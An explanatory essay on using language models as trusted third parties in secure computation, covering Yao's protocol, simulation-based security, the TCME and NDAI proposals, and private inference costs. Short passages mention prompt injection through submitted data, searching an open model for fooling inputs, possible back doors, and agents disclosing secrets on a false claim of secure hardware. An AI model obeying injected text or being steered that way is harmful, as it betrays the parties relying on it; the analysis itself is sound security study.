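# Can a language model serve as a trusted third party in secure computation?

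## The standard an ideal trusted third party sets

Secure computation is the branch of cryptography that deals with people who want a joint answer from data they will not show each other. Its best-known puzzle comes from Andrew Yao's 1982 paper *Protocols for Secure Computations*, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without learning anything more about each other's wealth. If they have a friend they both trust, each can tell the friend how much they have, and the friend can name the richer one and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers call this friend a trusted third party, and much of secure computation exists because rivals and strangers seldom have one.

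*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model, run under tight constraints, as a trusted third party for tasks too loosely specified for cryptography. Whether a model can fill that role depends on what the role requires, which cryptographers have spent four decades defining precisely.

Yao's own solution did not use the friend. Suppose Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a public key, with which anyone can scramble a number that only she can unscramble. Bob picks a large random number x, scrambles it with her key to get k, and sends her k − j + 1. Alice unscrambles ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The result in position j is Bob's x and the other nine are meaningless, but she cannot tell which is which. She replaces all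 ten results with their remainders modulo a random prime, leaves the first i unchanged, adds 1 to the others, and sends Bob the prime and the list. Bob compares the number in position j with the remainder of x modulo the prime and tells Alice the result. If they match, Alice has at least as much money as he does; otherwise, he is richer.

Alice has seen one number that looks random whatever Bob's fortune is, and Bob has seen ten numbers, of which he can recognise one. They no longer need the friend, but the message grows in proportion to the range of possible fortunes, and the protocol can only compare two fortunes.

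### The ideal functionality

In the general problem, n parties, P₁ to Pₙ, hold private inputs x₁ to xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) for an agreed function F. In the millionaires' problem, n is 2, and F is 1 if x₁ < x₂ and 0 otherwise. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson formalized the friend in *How to Play Any Mental Game* as an extra, trusted party. Each player gives this party a secret input, and it runs the prescribed program in private and announces the output. The players' task is to achieve the same correctness and privacy by themselves.

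An ideal functionality specifies exactly what the imaginary trusted party receives and from whom, what it computes, and what it returns to each participant. The participants may get different outputs, y₁ to yₙ. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) describes the ideal process as a "formal specification" of a task's security requirements. The trusted party does nothing outside the specification, so in the millionaires example the ideal friend keeps no record of the figures, doesn't comment on them, and remembers nothing about earlier pairs.

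Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with the whole ideal process, because separate tests for a correct answer and for leaks can miss a serious fault. A tutorial by Canetti, published in Rajsbaum's *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23*, gives a small example. Two parties each hold a bit and want the exclusive or, which is 1 when the bits differ. The first party sends its bit to the second, which announces the result. This leaks nothing beyond what the answer reveals, since each party can work out the other's bit from its own bit and the answer. The answer is also correct for whatever bit the second party decides to contribute. The protocol therefore passes both tests, even though the second party sees the first bit before choosing its own and so can make the answer whatever it likes. Comparison with the ideal process exposes this fault, because with an ideal trusted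 third party the second party would have to commit to its bit without seeing the first.

### Comparing the real world with the ideal one

Simulation-based security compares the real world, which has no trusted third party, with an ideal world that has one. A protocol is secure if the attacker could also do in the ideal world any damage it can do in the real one.

One reason for the roundabout wording is that attackers can have prior knowledge. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the example of an eavesdropper who already knows that an encrypted message is in English. The encryption did not leak that fact, so no scheme could satisfy a definition that required the eavesdropper to know nothing about the message. A better test is whether someone without the encrypted message could have learned as much.

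To prove that a protocol reveals no more than an ideal trusted third party would, cryptographers construct a simulator. In the simplest case, this is a program that receives only one party's input and prescribed output, and must fabricate that party's whole view of the protocol, meaning its input, its random choices and every message it received. If no efficient test can distinguish the fabricated view from the real one, the party learned nothing from the real messages beyond what its own input and output already implied. Alice's view of Yao's protocol is easy to fabricate, because the simulator can pick a random number to stand for Bob's message and attach the verdict.

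"No efficient test can tell" has an exact meaning as well. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, picture a judge who receives a sample from one of two sources and rules 0 or 1 on where it came from. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if the ruling of every judge with limited time is essentially unrelated to the truth. In Lindell's notation, for every efficient test D,

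|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(n),

where X is the real view, Y the fabricated one, and μ a negligible function of the security parameter n. The security parameter is a number the designers choose, for instance the length of a key. A function is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p, so that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n¹⁰⁰.

Engineers turn this into a number by fixing n. If the chance of failure is 2⁻ⁿ, setting n to 128 makes it about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An attacker who had made a trillion independent attempts every second since the Big Bang would have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of having succeeded at least once.

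A language model that gets 99 comparisons in 100 right fails with a probability of about 2⁻⁷, and it has no parameter that an operator can raise to reduce this to 2⁻¹²⁸. Cryptographers usually reduce error by repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues note that running a proof many times and taking a majority vote makes the error arbitrarily small, because each run uses fresh coin tosses. But every run of a model uses the same weights, so if its most likely answer to an input is wrong, voting over more runs makes that answer more likely to win.

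A further condition is that a protocol stays secure when other protocols run at the same time. Canetti points out that some protocols meet the basic definition but fail when as few as two copies run at once under a coordinated attack. His stricter framework therefore adds an outside environment that can exchange information with the attacker at any point during the run.

### What a perfect intermediary still permits

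The security a protocol needs depends on how its participants might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from everything it receives. Goldreich and colleagues call such parties passive and give the example of a voter who respects the majority's decision and would not alter the tally, but wants to find out who voted for whom. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Yao's protocol, as described above, is secure only against semi-honest parties, since Bob could lie to Alice in the last step. Yao also showed that other protocols can keep the chance of successful cheating below any chosen bound, though they require more communication.

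Security against semi-honest parties is a much weaker standard than security against malicious ones. A fair coin toss is trivial among semi-honest parties, because one of them can toss the coin and tell the others the result. Lindell calls semi-honesty a very weak model of an attacker, adequate where the parties essentially trust each other and only want no record of their data to turn up elsewhere. That might describe two hospitals, but not competitors with money at stake, for whom the malicious standard is the right one.

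Even the ideal world has to allow a malicious party some misbehavior. In Lindell's two-party version, the honest party sends its true input to the trusted party, while the malicious party may send its true input, another input of the same length, or a refusal. The trusted party computes the outputs and gives the malicious party its output first. The malicious party then decides whether the honest party receives its own.

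A party may lie about its own input, even to an ideal trusted third party. In his millionaires' problem, Yao saw that no protocol can stop Alice from acting as if she had a different fortune, and that a protocol can at most make this the only way to cheat. Such a lie can still spoil the answer. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka, 2025) presents an encrypted protocol for computing an average among a group of agents, and the result is wrong as soon as one agent misreports its starting value. The paper's remedy, taken from economics, is to add payments that leave an agent with almost nothing to gain by misreporting. In the ideal world, a liar must at least choose its false input without seeing the other parties' inputs. Lindell's example is a sealed-bid auction, where a dishonest bidder should not be able to bid exactly one dollar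 more than an honest rival.

A party may also learn whatever the output implies, so the secrecy a protocol can offer depends on the choice of F. If Alice has 9 million and learns that Bob is richer, she knows that he has 10, but an ideal third party would have revealed the same. When two parties ask for the sum of their inputs, each can find the other's input by subtraction. Goldreich and colleagues mention the extreme case of a function that returns all its inputs, for which the privacy condition holds but protects nobody.

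The third concession is early stopping, and Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties without a third cannot avoid it. Suppose they toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. At each round, each party needs a fallback bit in case the other stops responding. Cleve defined 4r + 1 cheaters. One quits at the start. Each of the others runs the honest program up to some round, looks at its own fallback bit, and depending on that bit quits either at once or one round later. The bias in the honest party's coin, averaged over all the cheaters, is at least ε/(4r + 1), where ½ + ε is the probability that two honest parties end with the same bit, so at least one cheater achieves at least that bias. For parties who always agree, ε is ½, and a protocol of 100 rounds leaves a bias of at least 0.5/401, about an eighth of a percentage point. Adding rounds lowers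 this bound only in proportion to 1/r, which is not negligible.

Cleve extended the result to larger groups in which half the members are faulty. The general theorem of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson has the same two cases. They write on the web page *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* that either most players are honest or the dishonest ones can suspend the run, though the others will catch them.

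Cleve's bound applies when the parties have only each other, not when a real third party releases every output at the same moment. A model acting as that third party might therefore offer something that two-party cryptography cannot. This advantage lasts only as long as neither party can unplug the machine after reading its own result.

### Substitutes for the intermediary

Three existing technologies do part of the friend's work. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) generalizes Yao's solution for the millionaires. The parties follow a protocol to compute F among themselves without showing each other their inputs. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, such protocols exist for every F that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Someone must first write F as an exact program or circuit, and the resources the protocol needs grow with its size.

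A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a point in a larger protocol where the protocol would work if an angel could vouch for one party's claim, and they wanted a proof that could replace the angel.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that is designed to keep its code and data out of reach of the machine's own operator. It can run ordinary software at close to normal speed and sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is called attestation. Parties who use a TEE have to trust the chip and its manufacturer rather than the mathematics that MPC relies on.

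All three need F written as a program. A sensible friend could judge whether two unpublished manuscripts contain the same idea, but nobody knows how to write that judgment as a circuit. A language model might be able to serve as the trusted third party for questions like this.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt into a sequence of tokens, and a neural network, whose weights were fixed by training, scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The software converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. It then draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.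 A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and at zero the software takes the highest-scoring token. The instructions and the parties' data enter as one sequence, and the network computes its scores from the whole sequence.

The random draw matters because cryptographers treat deterministic and randomised functions differently. If F is deterministic, each set of inputs has one right answer, and any variation between runs on the same inputs is an error. If F is randomised, as in a lottery or a random audit, each possible answer must occur with the right probability, and in the ideal world the trusted party makes the random choices itself. Checking each party's output separately is then not enough. In Lindell's example, two parties should each receive an independent random sample from their combined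 lists. A protocol that gives both the same sample passes a separate check of each output, but each party then knows exactly what the other received, which the ideal trusted party would never have disclosed. If a model takes the trusted party's place, anyone who can set the seed of the random draw, or rerun the model until it gives a convenient answer, has a power that no party has in the ideal world.

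### The checks a model must pass

Set beside the ideal functionality, the job comes down to six checks.

1. A defined task. The parties must settle F before anyone hands over a secret. Without it they have no ideal to compare the model with, and no answer counts as wrong.
2. A correct and repeatable answer. The model must return the value of F on the inputs it received, the same value on every run if F is deterministic, and the right distribution, with randomness outside any party's control, if it is not.
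3. Resistance to hostile inputs. A malicious party may submit any input it likes, but the only effect the ideal allows is a different argument to F. Text that a party supplies as data and the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection) changes F itself.
4. No retained data. In Lindell's account of protocols that call on a trusted party repeatedly, that party keeps no state between calls. A model that carries something over from one computation can leak it in the next.
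5. Bounded output. Each party gets its prescribed output and nothing more. The wording of an answer, its length and the time it took all count as output if someone can observe them.
6. A trustworthy machine. The trusted party of the definitions is incorruptible by assumption. A model runs on a computer that somebody owns, and the owner must have no way to read the inputs, swap the model or alter the answer.

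## What the parties must agree before a model receives their secrets

In cryptography, the parties define their task by writing down a function F. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed that parties who want to use a language model should instead agree on four things: the model, the prompt, a constraint on each party's input, and a constraint on the output. They call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME).

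### The millionaires, line by line

Their first example is Yao's puzzle. Alice and Bob agree on:

- a model, for instance Gemma, an open model from Google;
- a prompt, "Say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise?", with blanks for the two numbers;
- an input constraint, that A and B are 32-bit integers;
- an output constraint, that only the words "first" and "second" may leave.

Suppose Alice has 9 million and Bob has 7 million. Each sends a figure to the environment, where ordinary software checks that it is an integer of the right size and inserts it into the matching blank in the prompt. The model reads the completed prompt and outputs "first". A filter checks that this is one of the two permitted words and sends it to both parties. The environment then erases the run.

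The model and the prompt replace F. The word "otherwise" covers ties, so "second" tells Bob only that he has at least as much as Alice. The input constraint fixes the range (up to about 4.3 billion, if the integers are unsigned) and excludes any sentence that the model might take as an instruction. Yao's original protocol would need a list of 4.3 billion numbers to cover the same range, although later protocols are far more efficient.

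The output constraint protects privacy even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, because one answer chosen from two permitted words can carry at most one bit of information. But the constraint doesn't check whether the answer is true, so it would allow "second" even when Alice is richer.

Comparing two integers hardly requires a language model. When the cryptographer Schneier welcomed the idea of using models as trusted third parties in a March 2025 blog post, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a reader called Cigaes replied that Alice and Bob could agree on a trivial program and an interpreter to run it. Cigaes is right about this example, but Schneier gave better ones for which nobody can write a trivial program, such as judging which of two unpublished novels has more sex scenes or which of two business plans is the riskier investment. For these tasks, the parties have to submit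 whole documents, so they lose the tight input constraint that made comparing integers so safe.

### What the environment has to guarantee

The agreement protects the parties only if the system follows it, and Shumailov and colleagues require three properties. First, the model must be stateless, meaning that it cannot learn or retain anything from the data it handles, so the data cannot leak afterwards or affect later answers. Second, the system must have an explicit information flow, meaning that the parties fix in advance how data enters, moves through and leaves it, and can verify that the right model, prompt and constraints are in place. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task.

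For example, the parties could use an open model built directly into a chip. They would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They would then put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, allow it to answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and cut the power to erase its memory.

The chip is hypothetical, and Shumailov and colleagues describe all three properties as "currently only partially achievable". The protected graphics processors of the time had no built-in guarantee of statelessness, so an operator would have to switch them off and on between runs. Full verification required publishing the code and the weights, which in practice ruled out proprietary models. The model they tested for capability did badly on a simple graph-coloring check. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a later system that has been built.

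A more basic difficulty is that an imprecise question may have no F. Shumailov and colleagues admit that people can't always translate a request in ordinary language into a mathematical function. The parties could define F as whatever the agreed model returns for the agreed prompt. This makes F exact, at least if they also fix the random choices, but it also makes the model right by definition, so a party has no grounds to object to an absurd verdict. Or they could define F as the true answer to their question, but then they need to know how often the model finds it. The TCME proposal uses the second definition, since it requires a model that computes F accurately "to a degree that is acceptable to the users".

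### Two proposed uses

One of the proposal's four applications would let research groups find out whether they are competing. Senior researchers used to sort this out among themselves, which is harder in a field growing as fast as machine learning. In a TCME, each group submits a text list of its ongoing projects and can add an encrypted knowledge base, which is decrypted inside the environment. Models discuss the lists until they agree on an answer or stop without one. A separate enclave checks that the output is only a yes or a no.

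The groups still have to decide how similar two projects must be to count as overlapping. Two projects on making language models more honest overlap when described broadly but may have nothing in common when described in detail. A group could also list a project it has no intention of pursuing, just to learn whether a rival is working on it. Even an ideal third party would allow that lie. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the parties also need to agree on the number of runs. This is not among the four items, although Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the intermediary might have some discretion to refuse queries.

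The other application is an audit. A regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data as promised, for example by encrypting all stored passwords, and the company wants to keep its business secrets. They agree on a model that can read the company's code and database but change nothing, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". The proposed prompt tells the model to output YES "only if" the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. Both sides are notified if the model outputs YES.

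A model that never outputs YES would satisfy the literal wording of this prompt. Writing "if and only if" would fix that, but the parties would still have to agree on how much danger counts. The prompt also doesn't ensure that the company runs the same code the model reads, so a dishonest company could submit a clean copy. Rival AI developers auditing each other this way would face the same problem.

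### How a TCME compares with cryptography

Shumailov and colleagues set their proposal beside MPC and zero-knowledge proofs. In outline, the comparison is as follows.

| | TCME | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Loosely defined tasks on private data | A joint function of several parties' data | Convincing others of a claim without revealing the evidence |
| What users must trust | The model's ability and the environment around it | Mathematical assumptions, non-collusion between parties, or both | That false claims fail and that proofs leak nothing |
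| What drives computing cost | Running the model | Size and depth of the circuit | Size and depth of the circuit |
| Communication | One round, in proportion to the input | Can grow more slowly than the input | Can be a single message of constant size |

In Shumailov and colleagues' example of MPC, two companies want to count the age groups they both target. With five age groups, each company writes a list of five bits, using a one for each group it targets and a zero for each it doesn't. A circuit compares the lists and counts the positions where both have a one. One company encrypts the truth table of every gate. The other obtains the keys for its own bits, without revealing those bits, and evaluates the encrypted circuit to get the result. The work required grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, while a model's work stays roughly constant, so the researchers expect a TCME to require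 less work once the circuit is large enough.

Age groups are a weak example for this argument, because a thousand groups would still need only a thousand comparisons and an addition. The example also shows how easily parties can loosen a constraint by accident. The circuit has six possible outputs, 0 to 5, but the TCME version permits any floating-point number, which at 32 bits could carry billions of messages.

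Another limitation of zero-knowledge proofs is that they cover only the properties the buyer knows to ask about. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who thinks he is buying a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, and the buyer pays and receives an elephant. Every proof was valid, but an intermediary that could look at the product itself would have noticed that it wasn't a forklift.

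### What it costs to run the model under cryptography

Once its weights are fixed, a model is an exact function made up of additions, multiplications and a few nonlinear operations. In principle, the parties could define F as the agreed model's output and use an MPC protocol to compute it without a trusted machine.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It splits every number into three random pieces that add up to it and gives each of three servers two of the pieces, so no server can read the number alone. The servers can add these numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. The curves are harder still because they require comparisons, and *PUMA* replaces them with simple polynomials where possible. The best-known figure from this work is about five minutes per token, but in the measurements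 one token took 122 seconds after a four-token prompt and 200 seconds after an eight-token prompt, and two tokens took 365 seconds. The protection holds only if all three servers follow the protocol and no two pool their pieces.

Newer figures are better, but not by enough. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems of this kind. The largest model that anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. They projected the published costs to a model of 70 billion, which without encryption produces a token in tens of milliseconds:

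- The fastest two-server method would take about 115 seconds per token, plus some 20 minutes to deliver 1.4 terabytes of key material beforehand.
- The three-server method of Dong and colleagues would take about 27 minutes.
- A method for two parties without a helper would take about 2.3 hours.

Das and colleagues put the overhead at three to five orders of magnitude. They found that only one of the 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable, so their projections indicate scale but don't rank the methods. For rivals, the security assumptions matter as much as the speed. Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against semi-honest parties, and 4 protect against malicious ones.

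Recent improvements are modest by comparison. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made the best two-server method 1.24 to 1.50 times faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. It took 85.3 seconds to process a private 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor, and 21.6 seconds on eight.

A TCME that answers yes or no needs to produce only one token, so reading the inputs may take longer than writing the answer. The eight processors would need more than nine hours to read two manuscripts of 100,000 tokens each if the time grew in proportion to length, and they would need longer still because part of the work grows with the square of the length. If the model reasons before it answers, writing becomes the bottleneck again, since a thousand tokens of reasoning would take almost 19 days at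 27 minutes per token.

Proving that a model ran correctly has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, after 986 seconds of preparation. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about six cents. The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 percent of the time. It isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them. By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token, which would be enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but only on inputs of about a thousand tokens. FlashProve can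 provide only a limited number of proofs before it stops protecting the weights, but the design in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit.

Such proofs could help provide the verifiability a TCME needs by showing Alice and Bob that the agreed model, even a proprietary one, produced the answer from the agreed prompt. But whoever computes the proof has to run the model and sees both secrets while doing so. Hiding the secrets from that operator still requires either slow cryptography or protected hardware.

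### Selling a secret without showing it

Stephenson and colleagues chose protected hardware to address a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in the 1960s. A buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Their example is John Harrison, who built the clock that let sailors find their longitude. He showed it to the officials who were supposed to pay him, then waited some forty years for his full reward.

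In this model, an invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it and α₀ω if the seller has to develop it alone, where α₀ is at most 1. Once the seller reveals the invention, the buyer can take it without paying. The seller foresees this and keeps the invention secret, so the seller gets α₀ω and the buyer gets zero.

The proposed remedy, an NDAI agreement (the name combines NDA, a non-disclosure agreement, with AI), puts both sides' negotiators inside a TEE. The seller gives the invention to one AI agent and the buyer gives a budget to another. The seller's agent shows everything to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller if both sides accept, and deletes the session if either withdraws.

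With faithful agents and secure hardware, full disclosure becomes the only equilibrium. The agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives the seller a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2 of the value, where α₀ is the share the seller could get without the buyer. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's help and $2 million without. The deal adds $8 million, so the buyer pays $6 million (the seller's original $2 million plus half the gain) and keeps $4 million. Without the secure hardware, the seller would have had $2 million and the buyer nothing.

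Real agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues add a random error to the buyer's offer. If the offer is too low, the seller's agent rejects it and both sides lose the deal. An offer that is too high makes the buyer overpay, but never by more than the budget allows. They assume that the values of inventions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the seller's share is 60 percent. The buyer then profits on average as long as the errors stay below 0.4 in either direction, and a budget cap raises this limit to 0.6. Both limits are large, given that the average invention is worth 0.5.

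The room for error shrinks quickly as the seller's position improves. In a more extreme case, with errors of up to 2θ in either direction, the buyer's expected profit is (6 − 11θ)/24. This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, which requires α₀, the share of the invention's value that the seller can realize alone, to be below 1/11. The result also assumes that errors are random and average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a rival who deliberately steers the other side's agent.

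The hardware also cannot protect a secret of unlimited value. Stephenson and colleagues consider five TEE providers who each hold a piece of the secret, any three of whom could reconstruct it. If three colluding providers have a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, and each would lose $7.5 billion of business if caught, collusion becomes profitable when the secret is worth about $1 billion. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and their calculation omits the risk that an outsider breaks the hardware. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which addresses the same disclosure problem, still lists compliance and leakage among the difficulties of NDAI agreements.

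### How agents respond to evidence that they are safe

The economic argument depends on an agent that reveals everything when it is safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026) write in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that they began to doubt that language models behave this way after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. Players controlled by language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in secret under NDAI rules, although Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more.

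In the main study, from March 2026, an agent representing an inventor replied to an inquiry from an investor's agent. The study tested ten models on ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each combination (2,000 in all). Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). The average score was 0.303 when the prompt said the agent was not in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and 0.445 when the prompt claimed it was. When the agent could also call a tool to check the attestation, the average was 0.468 if the check passed and 0.091 if it failed.

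All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when given only the bare claim, by between 40 and 99 percent. After a passed check, seven disclosed more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three disclosed less, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from 0.569 to 0.163 even though the only change was the added proof of safety.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. Their evidence is indirect. No run took place in a real TEE, the "attestation" was a tool that returned true or false, and a cautious reply to an opening inquiry may just be good bargaining. The effect of the bare claim is harder to dismiss, and it is more worrying because anyone can put a false claim in a prompt. In a safer design, the inventor's own software, rather than the agent, would check the hardware's signature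 before sending the secret. The inventor could then instruct the agent to disclose it.

### Whether one trusted party has merely replaced another

An obvious objection to all these schemes is that the parties still have to trust somebody. Shumailov and colleagues concede in a footnote that a TCME replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that it requires a weaker kind of trust. Alice and Bob rely on the model's design, the fixed information flow and the absence of memory, all of which limit what the model could reveal, rather than on a human intermediary's honesty.

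Schneier adds that Alice and Bob can test the model "a gazillion times" in their own lab and delete it when the work is done, neither of which they can do with a friend. But if Bob has a copy of the model, he can also use it to search for inputs that fool it, a danger that Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge for open models. A reader using the name "lurker" asked on the blog how anyone would know that the model had been deleted, and whether its makers might have left a back door.

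The reply to the objection is much stronger for privacy than for correctness. A filter that passes only "first" or "second" limits what a model can leak through its answer, even if its makers were malicious. But a filter can't ensure that the answer is correct, so Alice and Bob still depend on the people who trained the model, and on their own tests, for a fair verdict.

The parties may also depend on the host. For a TCME built with present technology, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a neutral organization all participants trust to act fairly could run the model, with TEE-style guarantees to strengthen that trust. This host would have a smaller job than Yao's friend, since it must run the agreed software and leave the data alone but doesn't have to judge the manuscripts.

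## Getting a correct and repeatable answer

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on a model, a prompt and the constraints, and the environment returns "second". Alice, who hoped for "first", could object that the question has no definite answer, that the model answered it wrongly, or that the host ran a different model. Answering each objection requires separate evidence.

### Whether the question has an exact answer

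To prove the model correct, someone must show that M(x) = F(x) for every possible input x, where M(x) is the answer the model gives and F(x) is the answer it should give. This equation at least makes sense for the millionaires' problem, where F compares two integers, but there may be no way to define F for a question in ordinary language.

Schneier asks which of two unpublished novels has more sex scenes. Alice's novel might have four explicit scenes and three that cut away at the bedroom door, while Bob's has five explicit scenes and one that cuts away. Bob's has more if only explicit scenes count (5 to 4), but Alice's has more if all of them count (7 to 6). The prompt doesn't specify which rule applies, so nobody can prove either answer right. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this problem is to some extent inherent in their proposal, and that no further work would fully prove a TCME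 correct the way cryptographers prove a protocol correct.

The parties can add a definition of a scene to the prompt, but the definition can be ambiguous too. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) studies the translation of mathematical texts into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It shows that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. So no general method works for every text. But Alice and Bob only need to settle what one sentence means, and they can do that by asking each other, as long as they think of the awkward cases in advance.

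Alternatively, Alice and Bob could let people define F. A panel of readers could judge a sample of published novels, and Alice and Bob could count how often the model agrees with the panel. This would give them a statistical estimate of the model's error rate. If the model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so 3,000 tests without a mistake support a claim of at most one error in a thousand. Supporting the 2⁻¹²⁸ error rate that a cryptographer would want would take about 10³⁹ tests. The estimate also applies only to inputs that resemble the sample, and a malicious party will look for ones that don't.

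### An early test of accuracy

When F is exact, anyone can measure how often a model gets it right. Shumailov and colleagues did this with graph 3-coloring, a standard example from the theory of zero-knowledge proofs. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a valid 3-coloring gives each point one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. They generated 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 25 points, with each pair of points joined with probability 0.1, and asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model from 2024, to answer YES if a given coloring was valid and NO otherwise.

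The model was right 35 percent of the time. Of the colorings it accepted, 83 percent were valid (its precision), but it accepted only 14 percent of the valid ones (its recall). Shumailov and colleagues found the precision somewhat reassuring, but the three figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of all the colorings were valid. Per thousand colorings, the model would have accepted about 100 of the 730 valid ones and about 20 of the 270 invalid ones.

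| | Model answered YES | Model answered NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid coloring | 102 | 629 | 731 |
| Invalid coloring | 21 | 248 | 269 |

A program that always printed YES would have scored 73 percent, about twice the model's score. A YES from the model raised the chance that a coloring was valid from 73 to only 83 percent.

The prompt may be partly at fault. It gave the colors as 1 to 3, but the coloring in its example used 0, 1 and 2. A model that took the stated range literally would have been right to reject any coloring containing 0. So even for a textbook problem with an exact F, the prompt didn't quite match the function the researchers intended.

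The result is now mainly of historical interest. The prompt required a verdict alone and forbade the model to show any code. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often at writing a program to check a coloring than at checking it directly. Current models do much harder work of this kind. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 restate a software kit in formal languages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for real bugs, including some that depend on timing.

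Shumailov and colleagues therefore suggest combining models with ordinary programs. To check a coloring, a program only has to compare the colors at the two ends of each line, or about 30 lines in a graph of 25 points. The model could write this program and a separate enclave could run it. Or the model could write a circuit, which the parties would evaluate with MPC. Both approaches let rivals read the program and test it on invented data before they hand over any secrets. If the model can write the program from the task description alone, the model never receives the secrets.

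The program may still compute something slightly different from what the parties meant. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, make this point about formal proofs in general. They argue that a checked proof covers only its own specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. Some tasks also can't be done entirely by a program. Code can count the scenes in a novel, for example, but a model would have to mark them first.

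### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Answers vary between runs if the software draws tokens at random. They can also vary at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different replies.

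Rounding can make a model's answer depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 4 to 1,000 four times. Each addition gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds up the 4s first, it gets 16, and 1,000 + 16 is 1,016, which rounds to 1,020. If this total is the score for "first" and the score for "second" is 1,010, the model answers "second" when the total is 1,000 and "first" when it is 1,020.

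In a real model the discrepancies are far smaller in proportion, and they change the output only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so one changed token changes everything after it, as Solberg notes. Longer answers are therefore much less repeatable. If a near-tie flips one token in 10,000, a one-word verdict will change once in 10,000 runs, while a thousand tokens of reasoning will diverge in almost one run in ten.

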